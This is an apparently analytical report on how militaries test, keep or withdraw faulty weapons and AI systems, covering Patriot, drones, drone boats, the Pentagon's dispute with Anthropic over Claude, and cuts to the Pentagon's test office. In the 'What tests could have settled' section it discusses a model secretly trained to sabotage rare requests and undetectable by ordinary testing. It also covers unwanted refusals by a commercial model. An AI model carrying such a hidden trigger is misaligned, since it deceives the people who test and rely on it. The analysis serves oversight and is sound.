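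Fahey feared that one serious accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 or 20 years. The Army avoided an accident but still had no armed ground robots in its inventory almost a decade later. Shay, an Army officer, thought that halting the trial was wise for legal and ethical reasons, whatever the technical cause. But if the repaired robots were safe, some soldiers may have been shot in doorways that a robot could have entered first, though nobody has estimated how many.

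### Strike drones and drone boats

Recent cases involve systems with more autonomy, but much of the evidence comes from leaks to journalists. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Virtus, a strike drone from the German start-up Stark, had missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark replied that it had crashed its drones a hundred times and that this was how it developed them.

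That is a fair description of developmental testing, and four misses in a row rule out only hit rates above about 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But a buyer needs to know whether later versions did better. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved first orders from Stark and its competitor Helsing, worth roughly €270 million each. Germany was in a hurry to equip its new brigade in Lithuania and had few strike drones.

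Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that Ukraine was holding back new orders for Helsing's HX-2 drone after some had trouble taking off at the front. Helsing disputed the account. If the report was correct, Ukraine, which had other drones to choose from, became more cautious while Germany went ahead.

Soldiers of Ukraine's security service stopped using Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025. Anduril said that such setbacks are normal in weapons development and don't point to fundamental weaknesses in its technology. The soldiers could stop using the Altius without disproving this, because they needed working drones right away and Ukrainian factories were making many others.

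The US Navy's drone boats failed during tests, when nobody was under fire. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled off California because of a software fault and another had run into it. A few weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The boats' manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment.

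*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that more than a dozen drone boats had failed in another Navy exercise that year, which involved Anduril's software, and that sailors had warned of a possible loss of life. Anduril gave the same reply as it had about Altius. The Navy paused work with one supplier but continued to pursue drone boats. Officials can do this more easily when several companies make the boats and the software, because they can drop one product without giving up on drone boats altogether.

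### Comparing the explanations

The cases differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison can isolate a cause.

| System | Known faults | Who knew | Who decided | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Targeted friendly aircraft in tests | Testers and some Army staff | Air Force restricted it, Army kept it | None against ballistic missiles | Modified and still in service |
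| Sergeant York | Frequent breakdowns, weak against distant helicopters | Army, GAO, Congress | Defense secretary, against the Army's advice | Older Vulcan gun | Canceled |
| SWORDS | Moved without a command | Army and manufacturer | Army leaders and the commander in Iraq | Soldiers, or a gun on a tripod | Fixed positions, no further orders filled |
| Virtus | Reportedly missed four times | Armies at the trials, then the public | German government and parliament | Few comparable drones in German service | First order approved |
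| Altius in Ukraine | Reportedly crashed and missed | Soldiers using it | Ukraine's security service | Many other drones | Users stopped flying it |
| Navy drone boats | Reportedly stalled and collided | Navy and contractors | Defense Innovation Unit | Other suppliers | One contract paused |

Whether troops had a substitute seems to best explain these results. Without Patriot, troops would have had no comparable defense against ballistic missiles, while Ukrainian soldiers could replace Altius with another drone. The substitute can be worse than the system withdrawn. Weinberger maintained that the Sergeant York was better than any existing gun, but he canceled it because he thought the difference was too small to justify the cost. The useful measure is therefore how much protection troops would lose without the system, though people can disagree about this, as the Army and the test office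 did.

Money already spent is a weaker explanation for why faulty systems stay in service. The Sergeant York was cancelled in 1985 even though it had cost $1.8 billion. The earlier spending probably helped the program last that long, since each batch made finishing the next look cheaper than abandoning it. The expiring prices had a similar effect, although they concerned future spending.

Deaths don't reliably lead to withdrawal. Patriot killed three friendly airmen and stayed in service, while the Sergeant York and SWORDS were withdrawn without killing anyone in combat. But deaths did make people act faster. Testers had seen Patriot target friendly planes for years without getting the fault fixed. After it shot down a Tornado, commanders changed the launch procedure within days, and after the second shootdown the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire. The new launch procedure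 was improvised and did not prevent the second shootdown, which is a good reason to design restrictions before anyone dies.

Public test results seem to have mattered for the Sergeant York because they gave its critics in Congress evidence against it. Patriot's test failures attracted far less attention before 2003. However, publicity may partly result from a program already being in trouble, since people then leak more about it. The Sergeant York case also suggests that results need to reach someone who can stop the program and doesn't depend on its success. The Army bought 146 of the guns even though GAO had published warnings about them since 1980.

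Users who are free to refuse a system can act much faster than a ministry. Ukrainian soldiers could stop flying Altius without waiting for a report, and the commander in Iraq could park his robots behind sandbags. But users can judge a system only by what they have seen it do. A Patriot crew that had never fired at a friendly plane had no reason to distrust the system and couldn't have known what testers had seen on a range. Users may also reject equipment that a simple repair would make safe, as may have happened with SWORDS. Their refusal is most useful as an early warning that testers then investigate.

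All these cases are public because something went wrong or somebody objected, so they are a poor sample of military decisions. Suppose armed forces have 100 faulty systems, quietly withdraw 50 and keep the other 50. If the public hears about 5 of the withdrawn systems and 20 of those kept, it will look as though armed forces keep 80 percent of faulty systems. Public cases could also overstate how often systems are withdrawn, because a canceled program leaves contracts and audits behind, while a fault in a classified system that stays in service may never be disclosed.

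Successes are also missing from the cases people usually cite. The Army bought its Multiple Launch Rocket System under an accelerated plan much like the Sergeant York's. According to GAO, the Army began full production while the rockets still had problems with reliability and accuracy. It fielded them in just over six years, and few people now cite the program as a case of rushed testing. The rockets were a simpler weapon that didn't have to track moving targets, their reliability was only 1 percent below the minimum, and the Army had scheduled a second operational test before full production. A study that included such programs could show how often officials are right to accept a known fault.

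## Disputes between developers and the military over commercial models

In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude, a language model, after its developer, Anthropic, refused a contract term. Claude had not failed any publicly known military test. The order came in the first week of the war against Iran, when American forces were reportedly using Claude to help plan strikes.

An army can write requirements for a counter-drone gun because the gun has one purpose. Writing them for a general-purpose model is harder because the army may use it both to summarize maintenance reports and to rank targets, and the developer may have trained it for neither task. Much of the evidence about the model's faults, including the training data and the results of the developer's own tests, stays with the developer. The developer also decides what the next version will refuse to do and can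 limit the buyer's use through the contract.

A developer may have little control over a model once the military has it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts about Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic can't see military users' prompts, change a delivered model or shut it down. To update Claude, it has to train a replacement. Cloud companies and the department test each new model before the department approves it for operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. If the military broke a contractual limit, Anthropic would probably not know.

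### The two limits Anthropic kept

From the start, the military's contracts restricted its use of Claude. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

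That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil chatbot platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 strategy then required that term in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He told the Pentagon that the limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He objected to surveillance on different, mainly political grounds, because he thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

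A limit based on reliability should end once tests show that the model is reliable enough. Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, which suggests that he would eventually have lifted the limit on them. But the company also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". It doesn't seem to have published an error rate for Claude in a weapon or a score that would satisfy it, so the Pentagon had no test criterion to meet.

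The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, not the supplier, decide how the military uses a tool. The best example of the danger of giving a supplier a say came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research who led the negotiations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander with missiles approaching can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

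A military AI system can be unreliable even when its use is lawful. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy rather than law, so a contract for "all lawful uses" leaves reliability to the department's own tests and rules. That could be sensible if those tests and rules are strict.

### From ultimatum to designation

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the term. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

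Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized that ban.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page risk assessment by Michael. Michael wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Under Pentagon regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk. Michael had been negotiating with the company he was assessing. This conflict of interest resembles that of a program manager who signs off on the risks of their own weapon. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an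 agreement.

### Claude during the Iran war

The war began on February 28, the day after the ban. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so the military could lawfully keep using it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command used Claude in the first strikes for intelligence assessments and to identify targets. The military has confirmed only that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Claude's role in particular strikes, including the one on the school in Minab, is not publicly established.

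On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News reported that he would consider exemptions for critical missions with no workable alternative. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the ban, and National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reported in April that government staff and contractors could still use Claude. In late September, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) described the removal as continuing. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that it has finished.

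### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| The final, general term for the harm | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
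| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the appeals case, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a delivered model. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could influence later versions. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law.

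Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reasoning could cover any developer able to push a software update. That would make the label nearly useless for distinguishing dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones.

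The judges also disagreed about motive. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Lin gave more weight to Michael's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and to the announcement of the ban one day after Amodei's public refusal. The contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why Hegseth forbade a military contractor to use Claude for unrelated civilian work.

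Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a narrower meaning. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in mid-November.

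### What tests could have settled

Anthropic worried that Claude would attack when it shouldn't. The Pentagon had the opposite worry, that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", in the words of the ruling quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Testers can measure either error if it happens often enough. To check for refusals, they could give the model representative military requests and count clean trials, as they did with the gun. The government's main example of unwanted refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing the model on the agency's own requests would probably have revealed the problem beforehand.

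Deliberate sabotage is much harder to find. If a developer secretly trained a model to fail on one request in a million, 2,995 random test requests would have only a 0.3 percent chance of triggering the fault. The Pentagon's concern that a supplier could hide a change in a new model is therefore reasonable, and ordinary testing can't rule out such a change.

But the concern applies to every supplier. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the appeals hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", descriptions that also fit the models that would replace it.

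### Grok and the other replacements

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Days earlier, xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. The company blamed a change to the software and instructions around the model, not the model itself, so a test of the model alone could have missed the fault.

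When the Pentagon announced in December 2025 that Grok would join GenAI.mil, it described the platform's security level for sensitive unclassified information. A security level indicates how well a system protects data, not whether the model's answers are correct. The Pentagon also promised users live information from X, Musk's social network. Using this information makes testing harder because it changes constantly and an enemy can post false reports on X.

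In January 2026 Hegseth said leading models, including Grok, would soon be on the department's classified and unclassified networks. At the time, regulators in several countries were investigating Grok for producing sexualized images of real people without their consent. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" term for classified work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same month that officials at several federal agencies had raised concerns about the safety and reliability of xAI's tools.

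Hegseth said publicly that the department would judge models by whether they were accurate, relevant to the mission and free of "ideological constraints" on lawful military use, but he gave no minimum accuracy. The Pentagon may have tested Grok thoroughly in private, but it doesn't appear to have published results that would let anyone compare Grok with Claude.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems hours after the ban on Anthropic. It accepted lawful use in general but published a clause saying that its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The clause also cites the testing requirements of the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI said this would hold the Pentagon to the existing standards even if the department later changed its rules. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater"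 in an internal memo. The part on human control may add little, because the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The reference to testing could matter more if OpenAI can find out whether the Pentagon has done the tests.

### Withdrawal for reasons other than performance

When a test reveals a fault, officials can limit the withdrawal to the uses the fault affects. If Claude confused old and new satellite photographs, for example, the Pentagon could remove it from targeting and keep it for maintenance reports. A contract dispute doesn't show officials which uses to end, and the Pentagon chose to remove Claude everywhere. The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of reviewing each system separately.

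The six-month phase-out is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of sabotage, although it was a sensible precaution because removing software in the middle of a war can be more dangerous than keeping it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the department required it to keep supplying Claude while barring other contractors from using it. Lin also noted Hegseth's threat to declare the company essential to national defense, but that threat is less contradictory than it looks, because a buyer can value a product and still distrust the supplier. Michael's email on March 4 is stronger evidence that he did not expect sabotage.

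Every withdrawal of this kind is also a decision to field a replacement. Suppose an intelligence office uses Claude to summarize 1,000 reports a day and finds serious errors in 2 percent of the summaries. If the replacement makes serious errors in 5 percent, the office will get 30 more bad summaries a day. Testing each model on about 590 reports would give the office an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the models were equally good. The office could run this test in days, well within a six-month phase-out. It would have a reason to skip the test if its superiors had already ruled out keeping Claude.

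The ban may also make other developers less candid. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A company that admits its model is unsafe for some missions now has reason to fear losing all its military business, and that fear is a form of command pressure. The appeals court would answer that Anthropic lost the work for refusing a contract term, not for its warnings. A developer could accept every lawful use and still report faults, but it may not want to give officials evidence against its own product while they are choosing between suppliers.

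### Who should judge reliability

A developer knows best how its model was trained and where it has failed for other customers. But if it could also forbid a use, a private company would be deciding how much danger soldiers must accept, without knowing the mission or answering to voters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty this creates when operations depend on the supplier. Developers may also declare a model ready too soon, because they earn money by doing so.

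Military users know the mission and what would happen without the model, and their commanders are accountable for the result. But the officials who judge the tests may work for people who have promised quick delivery. The defense department can also rewrite the policies that limit its own use. Its testers may not know which faults to look for if they don't have access to the developer's evidence.

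An independent evaluator would have no product to sell and no delivery date to meet. But it would need both the company's secrets and classified details of operations, and either side could refuse to share them. It also wouldn't suffer if its caution left troops without a useful tool, and the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models would leave it little time. Courts can't fill the role. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, MeriTalk reported, it declined to take on "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war.

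The objections are weaker if no single party makes the whole decision. A contract could require the developer to disclose known failures and every change to the model, and to let an independent evaluator test it. A military official would then decide whether to use the model and sign for the residual risk. The developer could still decline to sell, and the Pentagon could still buy from someone else, which even Lin accepted. The contract would also have to protect a developer from exclusion for reporting a fault, because otherwise a competitor that had looked less carefully for faults might win the next order.

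## The independent test office and the effect of cutting it

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) has evaluated military systems since 1983, with no product to sell and no delivery date to meet. It can see classified data, and it judged the Sergeant York gun ineffective while the Army's leaders were praising the weapon. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian positions. The effect on military AI depends partly on how much power the office had before the cut and how many AI systems it examined.

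### Why Congress created the office

The military services already had their own independent testers. According to the National Academies, a 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress, and the deputy secretary of defense then told each service to assign the tests to a command separate from a weapon's developers and future users. But each command reported to its service's chief of staff, who might badly want the weapon.

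Congress created an independent test office above the services after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did poorly in tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the office. In 1986, after the Army ran unrealistic survivability tests on its Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress also gave the office oversight of live-fire testing.

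### What its independence consists of

The president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent, and must tell Congress the reasons for removing a director. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the director and staff are independent of every Pentagon official responsible for acquisition. The director can also take concerns directly to the defense secretary without anyone's approval.

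If the counter-drone gun is a major program, its operational test can't begin until the director has approved the plan, including the funding, in writing. This approval matters because the U.S. Code requires the program to pay for its own tests, so a program manager who is short of money has a reason to propose a small one. The director also decides how many guns the program must buy for testing. A program can't satisfy the law with simulation alone.

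After the test, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the gun is effective and suitable for combat. The two answers can differ. A gun might destroy all ten drones in a trial, for example, but a test that small probably doesn't show much. Congress must receive the same report the defense secretary received. The secretary can attach comments but can't shorten the report, for example by replacing a description of a problem at dusk with an overall passing rating.

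The department must wait for this report before it goes beyond a small first production run. Under the U.S. Code, one purpose of that run is to supply equipment for operational tests.

### What the director cannot stop

The director has no veto. If the director reports that the gun doesn't work, the department can still buy 500 of them the next day. This is reasonable, because the director doesn't answer for the soldiers who would face drones without a gun. But the report makes it harder to field a bad weapon without anyone in Congress knowing.

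The law holds up full production until the director reports, but the department can use a weapon before then. Congress allowed for this in 2006. If the department decides to put a major program into operational use before the full production decision, the director must report as soon as practicable afterwards.

That distinction makes the law less effective for software. A contractor can copy a trained model to 500 headquarters in an afternoon, while a factory needs months to build 500 guns. No step in copying a model closely resembles full-rate production, so the law may not require a report until after the time when it would be most useful.

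The director may advise on developmental testing but can't be responsible for it. The office therefore depends on others to find faults while they are still cheap to fix.

### Hegseth's order of May 2025

Hegseth gave his reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum of May 27. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help the department deploy the best systems quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians, including one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. He also ended its contractor support within seven days, and put the savings at more than $300 million a year. DefenseScoop reported that in a video the next day he said the aim was for troops to "get what they need faster".

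The case for the order is that the services have their own test agencies, and a second set of officials reading the same data costs money. The office would also keep the duties that Congress wrote into law. But the memorandum doesn't name any redundant functions, so outsiders can't judge whether the review was right. The savings are about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget that the department later proposed for 2027. The more serious argument is that the cuts would speed up programs, but the Pentagon's earlier studies of late programs found that faults in the weapons usually caused the delay.

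Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging" and warned that a skeleton crew could not oversee critical programs. In August 2026 two other Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, wrote to Hegseth asking him to reverse it. They also asked which studies supported the cuts and who calculated the savings (Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026).

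Hegseth chose Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties. Quade was still performing them in March 2026, without the Senate confirmation that the law requires of a director. Congress wanted a director whom the defense secretary could not appoint alone, though Quade's lack of confirmation doesn't show that his judgments were less independent.

### How large the cut was

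GAO published a table of the office's authorized civilian positions with its report of June 30, 2026. The totals here are sums of the figures in that table.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
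| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The land and expeditionary warfare unit, which would probably handle the counter-drone gun, lost 15 of its 19 positions and had regained one by January. The cyber unit was nearly back to its old size.

*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, a Breaking Defense article on the same audit, gives a higher starting figure of 126 civilian positions before the order, 106 of them filled. Warren and Norcross also give 126, citing a page of GAO's slides. Vacancies can't explain the whole gap between 126 and 89, because 106 positions were filled. GAO's table may omit some positions in units that the reorganization abolished, but it includes no explanation of the difference.

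In the week of the order, Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94 (82 civilians and 12 military members), a third starting count. Hegseth's limit of 45 covered both civilians and military personnel, whereas the 45 positions in January 2026 were all civilian. Depending on the starting count, he cut the office by 52, 66 or 76 percent. The cut was severe by any of the three counts, and the office has since recovered only part of it.

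The office's oversight list also shrank. It held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. This net drop of 92 fits the press figure of about 90 removals. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's table lists it as the number that remained. POGO compared the lists the office published in May and July 2025, counting only programs whose operational testing the office oversaw, and found a drop from 251 to 152.

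Hegseth's order doesn't explain all of these removals, because some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others. The office removed the rest because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary, which could reflect sensible priorities or a lack of staff. GAO's published summary doesn't give the number of programs removed for each reason.

Staff workload grew even though the list of programs got shorter. Based on the totals in GAO's table, the office went from about 3.0 programs per civilian position to 5.8 in June 2025, then down to 3.8 in January 2026. Those positions include administrative staff, so the number of programs per evaluator was higher.

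### What the audit shows

GAO concluded that the reorganization reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Its evidence includes interviews in which action officers, who each follow particular weapons, said they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A cyber specialist assigned to a gun turret, for example, probably couldn't learn to evaluate it in time for a trial the next month.

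Military Times (2026) reports that the gaps included electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can disable drones. The Pentagon also abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by its name, it was the unit most involved in new fields such as AI, though some of its staff may have continued that work elsewhere.

More immediately, ending contractor support made it hard for action officers to get the office's raw test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, stores the data, and work on its contract had stopped. Evaluators who can't see the raw data have to rely on the service's summary, and Congress created the office to avoid that.

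The office also lost rank. Its senior executives had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services. More junior officials took over the deputies' roles on top of their own work. A two-star general in charge of a program may find it easier to ignore an evaluator several grades below him, even if the evaluator has good data.

The action officers told GAO that all this raises the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They are well placed to know, but they had just lost most of their colleagues and have an interest in getting them back. GAO didn't quantify the risk. As Military Times points out, it also didn't identify any fielded system with a fault that the office had missed because of the cuts, so the audit doesn't show that the cuts caused an AI system to fail.

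The lack of a known failure is only weak reassurance, because GAO finished its audit 13 months after the order and major programs take years to reach troops. Some faults may also go unrecorded. Suppose one program in 20 has a serious fault that the service's testers miss but the office would have caught. If the office stopped examining 92 programs that still needed it, four or five such faults would go unrecorded. If half of those programs had already finished testing or been canceled, the number would be about two. The public might first hear of these faults after an accident.

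Congress had asked the office to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of the 2026 spending law's passage. The office had not reported by May 2026, and in June it was still analyzing its staff and workload.

Congress amended the law governing the office in December 2025. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an unofficial copy of the current text, includes amendments that require the defense secretary to request enough money for the office and to fund help from research centers. They set no minimum number of staff, so Hegseth and his critics can still disagree about what is enough. Another amendment requires the director to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A director could reasonably read that as an instruction to test earlier, but a program manager might cite it to oppose a test that would delay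 delivery.

### The gap in faster acquisition routes

Even a fully staffed office would have no explicit duty to examine many new systems. Its duties on test plans and reports apply to major defense acquisition programs, usually those above certain cost thresholds. The director can designate other programs as major, but the law does not require this when a system is dangerous.

Cost is a poor guide to how dangerous software is. A model that ranks targets may cost much less than a fleet of trucks, but its errors may kill many more people. The office's latest annual report has entries on an Army truck and an Army pay system, which may both deserve testing, although neither is used to select targets.

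The gap in oversight is easiest to measure in the middle tier of acquisition, a route that skips some of the usual steps to field equipment sooner. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110. GAO reported that action officers worried the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but it did not report that any service had done so.

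Faster routes suit AI because a model can be out of date before the paperwork for a conventional program is finished. Published accounts don't give the number of the 110 programs that use AI, however, and the department also has separate routes for software and urgent needs. In a December 2025 audit, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases contained some good testing practices, such as involving testers early, but that its policies for the middle tier and major programs largely lacked them.

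How the Army buys the counter-drone gun could matter more than the gun's score. If the Army buys it as a major program, the director approves the test plan and Congress gets a report. If the Army buys it through the middle tier and the director doesn't add it to the list, the Army's own testers may find the same 86 percent score and problem at dusk, but no one outside the Army has to check their interpretation of the data. The Army would still have to follow the testing rules for autonomous weapons, but the Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive them because they are department policy.

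In its letter to Congress, GAO made no recommendations but asked whether the law should explicitly require some oversight of middle-tier and classified programs. A modest rule would provide much of that oversight. The services could notify the office of every system that selects or recommends targets, whatever its price, and the director could then choose which to examine, since the office's 45 civilians could not examine them all.

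### What the office still examines

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, shows that the office still treats AI as part of its work. In the introduction, Quade lists autonomy and AI among the technologies that testers must be able to evaluate, and asks for sustained investment in test ranges that can imitate enemies who use AI. The programs the report covers include the MQ-25, an uncrewed Navy aircraft, and drones that Army aircraft launch in flight. A program's inclusion doesn't prove that anyone tested an AI component, and some of these systems may rely mostly on conventional software.

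As the department uses more AI, Quade particularly wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, often through surveys because there may be no other way. Surveys are useful for finding a confusing screen, but they can miss misplaced trust in the system. A soldier who approves every target without looking may report a light workload and no frustration. Testers would also need to plant errors, as suggested for Agent Network.

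He also plans to have developers build diagnostics into software so that testers can see problems both early and after release. That would suit systems that change in service better than a single trial does. He defends designed experiments and wants testers to keep checking simulations against physical tests. This work needs statisticians and people who know the weapon, and the office can now call on fewer of both.

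The largest change he describes is to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. The office would draw on data from all three, and from early use by troops. An evaluator who watched the gun's desert trials might ask, a year before the operational test, how it performs at dusk. Involving testers earlier, as GAO has long wanted, could save time and lives.

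Combining test data also makes independence harder to protect. The contractor chooses when to fly in its own trials, and if it prefers clear mornings, a combined record of 500 passes may contain very few at dusk. The law still bars a contractor from setting the criteria for the operational evaluation of its own system. But someone at the office has to notice which conditions are missing from the combined data, and that takes more time than reading the results of one well-planned trial.

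Quade also intends to overhaul the Pentagon's testing manuals, which could include the 2024 manual on AI. A revision could add methods for testing agentic systems, which the manual lacks, or remove safeguards that slow programs down.

### The reports disappear from public view

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, according to POGO. In mid-August, anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that by the end of the month readers needed a Defense Department identity card. A defense official said the reason was that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

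That risk is real, because a language model can compare hundreds of entries in minutes and find a weakness that several weapons share but no single entry makes obvious. But the department had cleared these reports for release, and foreign governments have had years to download them. Removing the old reports mostly inconveniences people who didn't keep copies, and POGO has put its own copies online. The Pentagon has a stronger case for leaving some details out of future reports, which it could do while still publishing an overall verdict on each weapon.

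POGO argues that the removal appears to break a law requiring the Pentagon to publish reports it must send to Congress. Congress must still receive a version without classified or restricted information. Members can act on that version, but the public reports also reached journalists, allied governments and soldiers who wanted to know what testers thought of their equipment. The next annual report is due on January 31, 2027.

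## British safety regulation after the Chinook and Nimrod losses

The American operational test office can report that a weapon doesn't work, but it can't stop anyone from using it. In British military aviation, a regulator outside the operating commands can restrict or suspend flying, and named officers, called duty holders, answer personally for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. Britain built this system after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An earlier dispute over the Chinook Mk2 helicopter, which like the Nimrod did not use AI, shows what could happen under the old system when test engineers objected.

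### Engine software that testers could not verify

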